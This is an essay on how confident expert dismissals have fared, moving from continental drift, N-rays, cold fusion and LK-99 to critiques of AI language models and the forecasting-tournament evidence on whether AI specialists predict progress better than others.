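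Many geologists, especially in the United States, objected that nothing could move a continent. Wegener had suggested forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that they were far too weak. Critics also doubted that continents could plough through the solid ocean floor. Books usually credit Rollin Chamberlin of the University of Chicago with the famous remark that to believe Wegener, geologists would have to forget everything they had learned in seventy years and start again. He seems to have been repeating something he heard a colleague say.

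Jeffreys was right about the forces, and continents move with pieces of the ocean floor, as parts of large plates, rather than ploughing through it. Wegener had also made mistakes, such as thinking that Greenland was moving away from Europe by metres a year, when the true rate is about two centimetres. But a bad explanation of how the continents moved was only weak evidence that they hadn't moved. The historian Naomi Oreskes argues in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999) that the lack of a known cause can't fully explain the rejection, since geologists had accepted the ice ages without agreeing on what caused them.

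The decisive evidence came from the sea floor. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews suggested that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools. The field reverses from time to time, so the rock on either side of a ridge should have matching magnetic stripes. Surveys had found very clear stripes by 1966, and within a few years most geologists accepted that the continents move, decades after Wegener died in 1930.

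### Three dismissals that held up

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at Nancy in France, announced a new kind of radiation called N-rays. They supposedly made a faint spark or a glowing screen slightly brighter, which observers judged by eye in a dark room. Dozens of scientists reported seeing the effect, but leading physicists in Britain and Germany could not. In September 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood went to Nancy to watch. Blondlot was using an aluminium prism to separate the rays, and when Wood secretly removed it in the dark, the measurements didn't change. Wood published his account in *Nature* about a week later, roughly a year and a half after Blondlot's announcement, and hardly anyone outside France believed in N-rays after that.

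Most physicists rejected cold fusion within a few weeks. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. They had passed a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode and reported more heat than the current could explain. Physicists objected that ordinary fusion of this kind would release about a trillion neutrons a second for each watt of heat, enough to endanger anyone in the room. The chemists had reported far fewer.

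Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment. Some announced success and then withdrew their claims, including a group at Georgia Tech whose neutron detector had been reacting to heat. At a physics meeting in Baltimore on 1 May, a team from Caltech reported that it had found neither excess heat nor neutrons, and in November a US government panel found no convincing evidence for cold fusion. A few researchers carried on. In 2019 a group funded by Google reported in *Nature* that several years of careful attempts had produced no sign of it.

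It took less than a month to settle whether LK-99 was a superconductor. In July 2023 a South Korean team claimed in papers posted online that this grey-black material, made from lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure. A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, and all the known ones need extreme cold or very high pressure. The team's evidence included a sharp drop in resistance at about 105°C and a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet.

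Many physicists doubted it immediately because similar claims had failed before. Other laboratories then showed that copper sulphide, an impurity in the samples, changes structure at about that temperature and that its resistance drops sharply. Weak ordinary magnetism could explain the floating. By mid-August a group at a Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart had grown crystals without the impurity, and they were insulators, with a resistance of millions of ohms.

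These cases also count against the first half of Clarke's law. Blondlot was 53 and Fleischmann 61. Both were distinguished, and both were wrong to say that something was possible and already happening. In 1977, Isaac Asimov suggested correcting the law to say that when the public rallies enthusiastically behind an idea that elderly scientists reject, the scientists are probably right. That fits cold fusion and LK-99, but neither Asimov nor Clarke based his rule on a count of cases.

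### Why a list of errors can't give an error rate

Suppose experts confidently dismiss 1,000 claims and are wrong about 30 of them, and people who collect famous errors hear about half of the wrong dismissals and 1% of the correct ones. The collectors would know about 15 wrong dismissals and about 10 correct ones, so 60% of the dismissals they know about would be wrong, compared with 3% of all dismissals. If the experts had been wrong about 300 claims, the collectors' figure would be about 96%. A collector who deliberately leaves out correct dismissals, as Clarke mostly did, would get 100% in both cases.

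Newcomb's 1901 article is an example. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make it rain by setting off explosives in the sky, and people had ridiculed the scientists who called the idea absurd. Newcomb sided with the scientists, and he was right. Hardly anybody remembers this, although it appears in the same article as his prediction about the watchmaker.

Most bad ideas disappear without anyone writing about them. Correct dismissals become famous mainly when many people believed the claim first, as they did with N-rays and cold fusion. So a list of debunked discoveries can't show how often expert dismissals are wrong either.

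A fair sample would have to be chosen without regard to how the predictions turned out. A researcher could, for example, take every new technical proposal that *Nature* discussed in 1936 and record what each expert said about it, favourable or not. She would need the exact words, including any conditions, and a date by which to judge them. Vannevar Bush, who had run American war research, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible for many years". The Soviet Union first flew a missile with about that range in 1957, and the researcher should decide whether twelve years counts as "many" before she looks up that date. She would also have to include proposals that succeeded, because an expert's dismissals are informative only if he dismisses a smaller share of those than of the proposals that failed.

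On one question, atomic energy, Badash and colleagues collected both the hopeful and the doubtful statements scientists made in the four decades before the discovery of fission. When American reporters asked five scientists about Rutherford's speech in 1933, three agreed with him and two didn't. In 1936 Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal of using atomic energy seemed. The chemist Frederick Soddy had expected success since the early 1900s, while the biologist J. B. S. Haldane thought it would come after travel to the Moon.

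The doubters included many of the people who knew most about the nucleus, and they were wrong about the long run. But they were all wrong about the same thing, so their errors count as one outcome. The optimists deserve only limited credit, because Soddy had no idea how to release the energy, and anyone who predicted that every technology would work one day would also have been right about atomic power.

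### Does it matter why the expert dismissed the claim?

A listener who doesn't know how often expert dismissals are wrong can still examine the critic's reasons. In most of these cases, the critic argued that the claim violated a well-tested law, that attempts to repeat a result had failed, that no known method would work, or that the idea sounded absurd.

A well-tested law is an excellent reason to dismiss a claim if the law covers it, as the conservation of energy covers perpetual-motion machines. Newcomb and Bickerton both used true physics, but each added a false assumption. Newcomb assumed that a bigger machine would keep the same design, and Bickerton assumed that the fuel had to escape Earth's gravity along with the cargo. The argument against cold fusion from missing neutrons also had a gap, since it assumed that fusion works the same way inside palladium as it does elsewhere. Supporters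 of cold fusion denied this, so it took the failed replications to settle the matter.

Failed replications are strong evidence against a claim because they test something that supposedly works already. Newcomb also pointed out that every attempt to build a flying machine had failed, but those failures showed only that particular designs didn't work. A replication can also fail because it was done badly. Supporters of cold fusion said that other laboratories had prepared the palladium badly, which was a fair objection in April 1989 but a much weaker one thirty years later.

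A claim that no known method would work can become false within a year. It also depends on what the speaker knows. Campbell could have found better calculations in a paper that rocket pioneer Robert Goddard had published two decades earlier. Such a claim can still be good practical advice. For example, anyone who decided against investing in atomic power in 1934 because of Rutherford's speech would have chosen sensibly.

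The weakest reason to dismiss an idea is that it sounds absurd, because new ideas often do. Richard Woolley, the new Astronomer Royal, called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956, a year before the first satellite. He seems to have had a better reason, which people who quote him leave out. According to press reports, he thought nobody would ever put up the money.

The cases fit this order quite well, but the fit would be more convincing if somebody had sorted them before knowing how they ended. Comparing each critic's conclusion with what their evidence ruled out may be more useful.

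| Dismissal | What the evidence ruled out | What the critics concluded | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, 1903 | Endlessly enlarging one design | Known means can't carry men long distances by air | No |
| Rutherford, 1933 | Net power from firing protons at atoms | In the broad versions, no useful power from atoms | No |
| Wegener's critics, 1920s | The forces Wegener proposed | The continents haven't moved | No |
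| N-rays, 1904 | Readings that depended on the prism | The rays don't exist | Yes |
| Cold fusion, 1989 | Excess heat and neutrons in careful repeats | The Utah cells produced no fusion | Yes |
| LK-99, 2023 | Superconductivity in pure crystals | LK-99 isn't a superconductor | Yes |

In the first three rows, the critics had good evidence against one way of doing something but rejected every other way as well. In the last three, the critics concluded little more than their evidence showed. For example, showing that LK-99 isn't a room-temperature superconductor didn't require showing that such superconductors are impossible.

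### Dreyfus on artificial intelligence

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then teaching at MIT, attacked AI research in a 1965 paper called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. The programs of the time followed rules that people had written. Dreyfus argued that human beings instead tolerate ambiguity, notice what matters without checking every possibility, and rely on a vague awareness of the whole situation. He expected the early progress on simple problems to stall when researchers tried harder ones.

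AI researchers mostly ignored or mocked him, but the field ran into these problems in the following decades. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed several well-known forecasts in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014) and thought his had held up remarkably well, particularly compared with the researchers' own. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, had said in the late 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty.

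Dreyfus did less well on some particulars, most famously chess. He wrote that no program could yet play even amateur chess, and in 1967 he lost to one called Mac Hack. He insisted that he had only been describing the programs of 1965, though people often repeat his remark as a claim that computers would never play well. But he did think searching through huge numbers of moves was a poor substitute for a human player's sense of where to look, and in 1997 a machine that relied heavily on such searching beat the world champion.

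His argument was strongest against programs built from hand-written rules. It applied much less to systems that learn from examples, such as the language models that now handle many ambiguous sentences. When he expanded the paper into a book in 1972, he called it *What Computers Can't Do*, a broader claim than an argument about the programs of the day could support.

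## How have confident dismissals of AI capabilities fared?

Since 2019, several well-known researchers and writers have said that AI systems couldn't do particular things, and anyone could later check whether newer systems did them. People who collect such statements, as Arthur C. Clarke did, tend to pick the ones that turned out to be wrong, so the famous cases don't show how often such dismissals are wrong. They do show which parts of a dismissal a test can settle.

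### Gary Marcus's questions for GPT-2 and GPT-3

In late 2019 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus began testing GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by having it continue passages he had started. When a passage added one trophy to two already on a table, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It gave 24 as the number of cookies on four plates with one cookie each, and it wrote that someone who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English. Marcus published these examples in January 2020, in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, and reported that GPT-2 had scored about 20.6% on a small benchmark of his own.

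He was right about GPT-2. He concluded that the system had no idea what it was talking about and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. He didn't predict that a larger model of the same kind would still get the trophies wrong. But his advice implied that more data and computing power wouldn't be enough, which could be checked against later systems.

A few months later, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Many people thought its fluent writing might be a significant advance towards general intelligence. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted this in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020). In one of their prompts, a thirsty person pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

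In *My Bet* (2022), Scott Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 fifteen of the prompts that earlier models had failed. He reported that it got five to seven of the nine GPT-2 prompts right, depending on how strictly one marked them, and he gave it 4.5 out of 6 on the GPT-3 prompts. He also tried questions similar to the GPT-2 prompts, to make sure that OpenAI hadn't just added Marcus's examples by hand.

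Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could find improvement but not deterioration. They ran 80 of their examples through the newer version, which succeeded on 50%, compared with 45% in 2020. It did worse on some examples. In 2020, GPT-3 correctly answered that if two of six frogs leave a log and three others join, there are seven frogs, but the newer version answered five.

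Their objection is good, because GPT-3's answers varied from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model gets every question right 45% of the time, at random, and never improves. If someone collects the questions it failed and asks them again, it will get about 45% of them right and seem to have improved. Alexander's model did better than 45%, but on only fifteen questions. Davis and Marcus's set was also biased, because they had designed the questions to be difficult and thrown out those that a game running on GPT-3 answered sensibly.

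GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and answered all fifteen of Alexander's questions correctly, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*. Readers pointed out that the questions had been online for years, and that Marcus himself had warned against testing models on well-known examples word for word. One reader changed a couple of the questions and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Another noted that the articles about these failures contained GPT-3's wrong answers, which wouldn't obviously help a model find better ones.

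Marcus's examples accurately described the models he tested, but most of the failures disappeared in later models within about three years, without the change of approach he had recommended.

### The object on the table

In 2019, Yann LeCun defended GPT-2 against Marcus, saying that it had trouble with the trophies because nobody had trained it on numbers. By January 2022 he was making a stronger claim about the limits of text than Marcus had made about GPT-2. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Yann LeCun*, he gave the example of pushing a table with an object on it. Everyone knows that the object will move too, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, so a machine trained only on text would never learn it, even if it was "GPT-5000".

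He deserves credit for making a risky prediction, but it failed quickly. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, noted in his essay *Situational Awareness* that a year later GPT-4 could easily reason about such situations. A strict defender of the prediction could discount GPT-4 because it had also learned from images, but the first version of ChatGPT, which had learned only from text, could answer such questions too.

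LeCun seems to have wrongly assumed that if no text states a fact, no text contains enough information to work it out. Many stories and instruction manuals describe people carrying trays and pushing carts, and physics textbooks explain friction. A model that learns to predict such text can pick up the general rule without reading about LeCun's table.

He argued more broadly that text contains very little of the information about the world that a machine needs. The failure of his example counts against that argument but doesn't refute it. A system could know that the object moves with the table and still be unable to guide a robot's hand across the table.

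### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

In June 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote in *The Economist* about questions that he and a colleague, David Bender, had put to GPT-3. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, and GPT-3 answered October 2016. Hofstadter wrote that GPT-3 was clueless and had no idea that it was.

*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* reported a retest in which GPT-3 could often identify nonsense questions if the instructions said that some questions might be nonsense and that it should answer those with "yo be real". Readers who tried this got mixed results. In one test, GPT-3 also answered "yo be real" to a sensible question about how large a house the writer Lysander Spooner grew up in.

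One reader defended Hofstadter by arguing that the warning made the task much easier. Without it, a reasonable prior might be that one question in 10,000 is nonsense, and reaching 80% confidence that a particular question is nonsense would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 40,000. With the warning, the prior might be one in three, and a ratio of 8 would be enough. A few crude signs, such as "Egypt" and "transported" next to the name of a bridge, might supply that much. So the retest showed that GPT-3 could detect some nonsense when warned about it, but Hofstadter was right that it didn't do so without a warning.

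Another reader reported that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, answered all of Hofstadter's questions correctly without being warned that they might be nonsense. One of the questions may not have been nonsense. Hofstadter asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and a reader pointed out that an asylum seeker had walked through the Channel Tunnel in about 11 hours.

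Hofstadter changed his mind the next year (*Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI*). In an interview, he called the experience traumatic because some of his core beliefs were collapsing, and he said that AI might soon leave humans far behind. People who have publicly rejected a technology have reasons not to reverse themselves, so his reversal is stronger evidence than the same statement from someone who had always been enthusiastic, though his new opinion isn't automatically better than his old one.

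### An economist and a machine-learning researcher

After ChatGPT got a D on the economist Bryan Caplan's midterm exam in January 2023, Caplan bet that no AI would get A's on his exams before 2029. Three months later GPT-4 got an A on the same exam, according to *On overexcitable children* by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working at OpenAI. Aaronson adds that GPT-4's training data ended before the exam became public, so it couldn't have memorised the answers.

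A technicality kept Caplan from conceding the bet immediately, but he admitted that he had been wrong. He wrote that AI enthusiasts had "cried wolf for decades" and that GPT-4 was the wolf. Caplan had made dozens of successful predictions before this bet, but many of his bets had been against dramatic change. Such a record shows less skill than it seems to, for the same reason that Finley's tornado record did.

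Researchers who worked on the models every day made similar mistakes. Nicholas Carlini, who is known for finding security weaknesses in machine-learning systems, looks back in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* at talks he gave between about 2018 and 2021. He says he was "clearly and obviously wrong" about language models. He had thought they were fun toys with no practical use, and still thought so after GPT-3. He knew a great deal about how the models worked and how to break them, but this didn't help him predict what larger ones would be good for.

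### Mathematicians and FrontierMath

In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. The best models solved fewer than 2% of them. Epoch showed some of the hardest problems to leading mathematicians. Terence Tao thought AI would not be able to solve them for at least several years. Timothy Gowers said that getting even one right would be well beyond what AI could do at the time.

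A month later OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. However, about a quarter of the problems were much easier than those that Tao and Gowers had seen, and OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems. The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public scored about 10% when Epoch tested it.

In July 2025 Epoch added a harder fourth tier of 50 problems, and the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, Epoch had corrected the set and cut it to 43 problems, and GPT-6 Astra had solved all but one. It then solved the last one too, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported. This was less than two years after Tao predicted that AI would need "several years at least."

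Gowers's statement held up better, because it was about what AI could do in 2024. The result doesn't mean Astra can do everything a research mathematician does. FrontierMath problems have definite answers that a computer can check, and a model can sometimes reach the right answer without a proof. Still, the mathematicians had said finding those answers would be hard for AI, and the forecast of how long it would stay hard was wrong.

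Tao and Gowers were excellent judges of how hard the problems were for people, but their training had not given them practice at predicting how fast AI would improve.

### Dismissals that were right

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, many of them still unsolved. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website that lists them, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. Bloom had listed the problems as open only because he didn't know about those papers. Weil deleted his post.

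Bloom's dismissal was about as well supported as a dismissal can be. He was an expert on these particular problems, he knew what "open" meant on his own website, and anyone could look up the papers. He also rejected only what the evidence ruled out. He didn't say that AI would never solve an Erdős problem, or that GPT-5 was useless, since finding forgotten papers helps mathematicians.

AI systems began to produce new solutions soon afterwards. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and a program called Aristotle produced a proof for problem 728 on Bloom's list and verified it in Lean, a proof-checking language. Tao judged that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously and that, as far as anyone knew, no earlier paper contained the result. In several other cases, people announced a new solution and later found an old one in the literature, so Bloom's objection remained useful.

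In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians, including Bloom and Gowers, checked the argument and wrote a paper explaining it. The problem was far more important than the earlier ones, and the evidence was much better than in October.

Other claims have not yet been checked this way. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to The Next Web, many come with Lean proofs, which others can run, and OpenAI acknowledges that the rest could contain errors. It would be a mistake to dismiss or accept all 722. A reader can ask whether each one has a Lean proof, whether the formal statement matches the claimed theorem, and whether the result is new.

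Marcus has also made dismissals that held up. In March 2024 he predicted that there would be no massive advance that year, that GPT-5 would either not appear or disappoint, and that nobody would find a robust solution to "hallucinations", the false statements that language models make up. GPT-5 didn't appear until August 2025, and models still made things up. R&D World notes that he also expected GPT-5 to be underwhelming, and that many users were unhappy with it when it came out. That last prediction is hard to score because a model can disappoint people who had very high expectations and still be better than the one before it.

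### Confident predictions of success

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was completely obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Five years later hospitals still needed radiologists to read scans. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025.

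Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. Programs can match radiologists at finding some conditions in some kinds of scan. But radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, decide which scans to order, and deal with unusual cases. Hinton knew a lot about image recognition but much less about what radiologists do, so the question was partly outside his field. If people had followed his advice, there would now be too few radiologists.

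Predictions of general AI have a poor record too. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In July 2020 Elon Musk told *The New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In March 2024 he said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Both of Musk's dates have passed, and in the arguments over Astra in September 2026 many researchers still didn't think either prediction had come true.

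Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay is harder to score because its main forecast isn't due yet. He called it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. In March 2026, *How did Leopold do* (2026) graded his other predictions and found that his clearest miss was on revenue. He had predicted sales at a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the best figure as of March was $60 billion. Claude, an AI model, did most of the grading, so a human should probably check it before relying on it.

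Enthusiasts can also be too quick to say they have won. Alexander wrote *My Bet* because a reader called Vitor doubted that image generators would soon be able to follow complicated descriptions, such as a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its beak. They agreed on five descriptions and a deadline of June 2025. Three months later, in 2022, Alexander announced that he had won, but he withdrew the claim after readers disagreed about whether the pictures matched. OpenAI's image generator later passed the test before the deadline, so Alexander's prediction was correct.

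### What happens to "it doesn't understand"

Most of the dismissals that failed included both a claim that a system couldn't do some task and an explanation of what this revealed about the system.

| Speaker and field | What a test could score | Result | What people still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, cognitive science (2020) | GPT-2 fails simple questions about counting and location | True of GPT-2, but GPT-4 answered them | Whether language models have a robust model of the world |
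| LeCun, machine learning (2022) | A model trained on text won't learn that objects move with a table | False | Whether text can teach human-level common sense |
| Hofstadter, cognitive science (2022) | GPT-3 gives serious answers to nonsense | True without a warning, but ChatGPT did better | Whether the models grasp the ideas they write about |
| Caplan, economics (2023) | No AI gets A's on his exams before 2029 | GPT-4 got one within months | Nothing |
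| Tao, mathematics (2024) | The hardest FrontierMath problems resist AI for several years | False | Nothing |
| Bloom, mathematics (2025) | GPT-5 didn't solve ten open Erdős problems | True | Nothing |

Caplan, Tao and Bloom didn't claim that anything deeper followed, so the result settled the matter. Marcus, LeCun and Hofstadter each made a second claim that was still open to argument after the example failed.

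Marcus doesn't think he has changed his position. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, he says his point in 2019 was that language models lack robust models of how events unfold, not that they fail at arithmetic, and he stands by this "100%". That matches what he wrote at the time. People who accuse him of moving the goalposts often confuse his examples with his conclusion.

But he used the examples as evidence for the conclusion. If getting the trophy question wrong makes it more likely that a system has no model of the world, then getting it right must make that less likely, though perhaps only slightly, especially if the system could have seen the question before.

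*Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, also by Alexander, describes how Marcus could keep his conclusion whatever the results. Alexander reads Marcus as believing that even a model that answered every reasoning problem would be using something like a giant lookup table. Alexander suspects that people don't have neat models of the world either, only messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well.

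Marcus's supporters can fairly answer part of this by pointing out that two systems can give the same answers for different reasons, and that the difference may matter later. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention pigeons that learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen. Hardly anyone concludes that the pigeons could reason about people. But showing that a pigeon lacks some ability requires finding a task where the lack makes a difference. If no task would ever reveal the lack, nobody can use the claim to predict anything.

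Confident claims that the models *do* understand have the same problem. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, told *The New Yorker* in 2019 that predicting the next word perfectly would be equivalent to understanding. No system predicts perfectly, so nobody can test this, and Marcus can reply that prediction is only one part of understanding. LeCun told Fridman in 2022 that he avoids arguments over whether a system is "just statistics" because he finds them pointless and thinks intelligence may well be a particular kind of statistics.

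### Reliability and generality

LeCun and Marcus can also reply that their critics have been judging the wrong claims. Their main complaint is that language models are unreliable and handle unfamiliar problems poorly. Marcus told an audience at the Royal Society in 2025 that these systems often have trouble with material unlike what they were trained on, and that he had written about this in 1998. He made the same argument about an Apple study of reasoning models in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. In the R&D World article that reports his speech, Greg Brockman of OpenAI agrees that the models are "very jagged", superhuman at some tasks and bad at some basic ones.

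A single success is weak evidence of reliability. The economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3 whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed, and it answered yes. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) quotes the three answers he got when he repeated the question: it depended on whether he had a TV, no, and yes. An enthusiast and a sceptic could both be right about this example, one in saying that GPT-3 can answer the question and the other in saying that it can't be trusted to.

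GPT-4's fifteen correct answers don't settle the matter either, because a model that gets one question in ten wrong will still get fifteen in a row right about 21% of the time. To be reasonably sure that a model fails on fewer than 1% of questions of some kind, a tester needs to see it answer about 300 of them without a mistake. Small error rates matter in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 50-step job without an error only about 60% of the time, compared with about 95% if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time.

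A fair test of Marcus's claim would use hundreds of new questions that the developer has never seen, with several versions of each. Marcus would have to name the kind of question and the error rate in advance. A reader of *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* suggested a simpler test. If some class of problems is hard for language models, someone should be able to build a benchmark that successive generations of models keep failing.

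Another reader thought this was unfair to the critics because nobody has an exact description of human flexibility. Finding new things that a model can't do may be the only way to tell whether it has that flexibility. That is reasonable as long as the new failures concern important abilities. But if each new model passes the previous tests and critics need harder ones, the gap between models and people is shrinking, even if it never closes.

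Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a measurable claim. They compared how people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The final verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people often became less confident or declined to judge, while the models tended to stay confident. Researchers could repeat the comparison with each new model. If the models began to lower their confidence as people do, that part of the criticism would no longer apply.

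LeCun's claims about learning are also testable. He has been asking since at least 2022 why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours when machines need far more practice. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* gives another example, a ten-year-old who learns to clear the table and fill the dishwasher after being shown once. A robot that learned to load an unfamiliar dishwasher from one demonstration would count against his claims, but a robotaxi that drives well after millions of miles of training does not, because his point is about how much practice machines need.

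When Fridman asked about François Chollet's ARC test in 2022, LeCun said it was far outside his radar and not really relevant in the short term. By 2026, The Decoder reported, LeCun was defining intelligence as what a system does with new problems it hasn't trained for. Chollet designed the ARC benchmarks to measure something close to this, so Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to LeCun's definition, though less so to his claims about the physical world.

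Marcus has agreed to one public test of generality, a bet with Miles Brundage. If AI can do at least eight of their ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those stakes, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. The bet is still open, and in September 2026 Marcus knew of no AI that had managed any of the tasks. Several tasks require brilliant work, not just reliable work, so Marcus could win even if AI became as dependable as an ordinary professional.

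## Do AI specialists forecast AI progress better than other people?

In the best comparison so far, AI specialists gave higher probabilities than superforecasters did to the progress that happened, but both groups expected much less progress than there was. Famous misses such as Terence Tao's don't show whether specialists forecast better, because people remember them for being wrong. A forecasting tournament avoids this problem because everybody answers the same questions beforehand and the organisers can score every answer.

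### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk. They discussed their forecasts in teams, wrote out their reasons, and stopped revising their answers on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

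By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute published its scoring that September. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, highlights four AI results that surprised the participants.

| What happened | Probability from AI specialists | Probability from superforecasters | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
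| The top score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| The top score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| The top score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The last column is a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly each result favours the specialists' forecast over the superforecasters'. All four results depended mostly on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one result than to four, and a single ratio of about 3 is modest evidence. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be very strong evidence if the results were independent.

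The specialists also did badly. Scored as a yes-or-no forecast, their 8.6% for the olympiad has a Brier score of 0.84 (lower is better), and the superforecasters' 2.3% has a score of 0.95. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

There weren't many specialists, either. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation) reports that nine AI specialists gave a date for "advanced AI" and only five answered a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). At least nine others must have answered neither question, because 23 filled in the survey afterwards. If the four scored questions drew similar numbers, one specialist with unusual views could have moved the group's figure noticeably. On the AGI question, the spread of the specialists' estimates more than tripled during the tournament, which can easily happen in a group of five when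 one person changes their mind.

The specialists may also have done better because they tended to expect more progress, rather than because they had more insight. Experts on climate technology also expected more progress than the superforecasters did, but their forecasts were less accurate. They thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters said $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

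People who work on a technology may expect a lot from it, which helps their forecasting scores when the technology moves fast and hurts them when it doesn't. To tell this optimism apart from skill, a researcher would need to find AI questions where the hoped-for progress never came and check whether specialists gave those lower probabilities. The four surprises can't provide that test because they all went the same way.

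Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough to be chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is about like ranking third from the bottom in a class of 100. Tetlock's earlier study of political experts similarly found that some knowledge helped but further knowledge added little.

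### Two rules that nobody beat

Individual participants did no better than two rules that need no judgement, one predicting no change and the other extending the recent trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both rules.

The good score for "no change" must come from outside the four AI results, though, because the systems improved a lot in all four.

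Combining people's forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing which kind of person to ask. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, an advantage several times larger than the gap between any two groups. The median was probably more accurate than a forecast of no change, but there was no sign that it was more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

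In the tournament, both superforecasters and experts forecast less spending on AI than past trends implied. The median superforecaster predicted that the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 would spend $35 million on computing, and the median expert, counting experts in all fields, predicted $60 million. Hadshar compares these answers with figures from Epoch AI, which put the largest reasonable training run at $60 million already in 2023. For the years up to 2050, the superforecasters' answers implied that spending would grow 6% to 11% a year, and the experts' implied 6% to 20%. Epoch's extension of past spending gave 34% to 91%.

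The participants had fair reasons to think growth might slow. Training costs seemed to have stuck at about $10 million, technology companies were tightening their budgets, and researchers were running short of text to train on. But a thoughtful person can nearly always find several such reasons, even in years when the trend continues, so finding them is weak evidence that it is about to stop.

The trend rule also fails if it is extended far enough. At 91% growth a year, a $60 million training run would cost more than a quadrillion dollars by 2050, roughly ten times what the world now produces in a year. The sceptics are therefore right that growth in spending must slow at some point, but the rule provides no good way to predict when, and the tournament's participants didn't have one either.

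### The expert panel and fifteen programming problems

The institute now also runs a regular survey of AI forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says its experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and people who work on policy. The "median expert" in its results may therefore be an economist, and the panel's accuracy doesn't reflect the knowledge of AI specialists alone.

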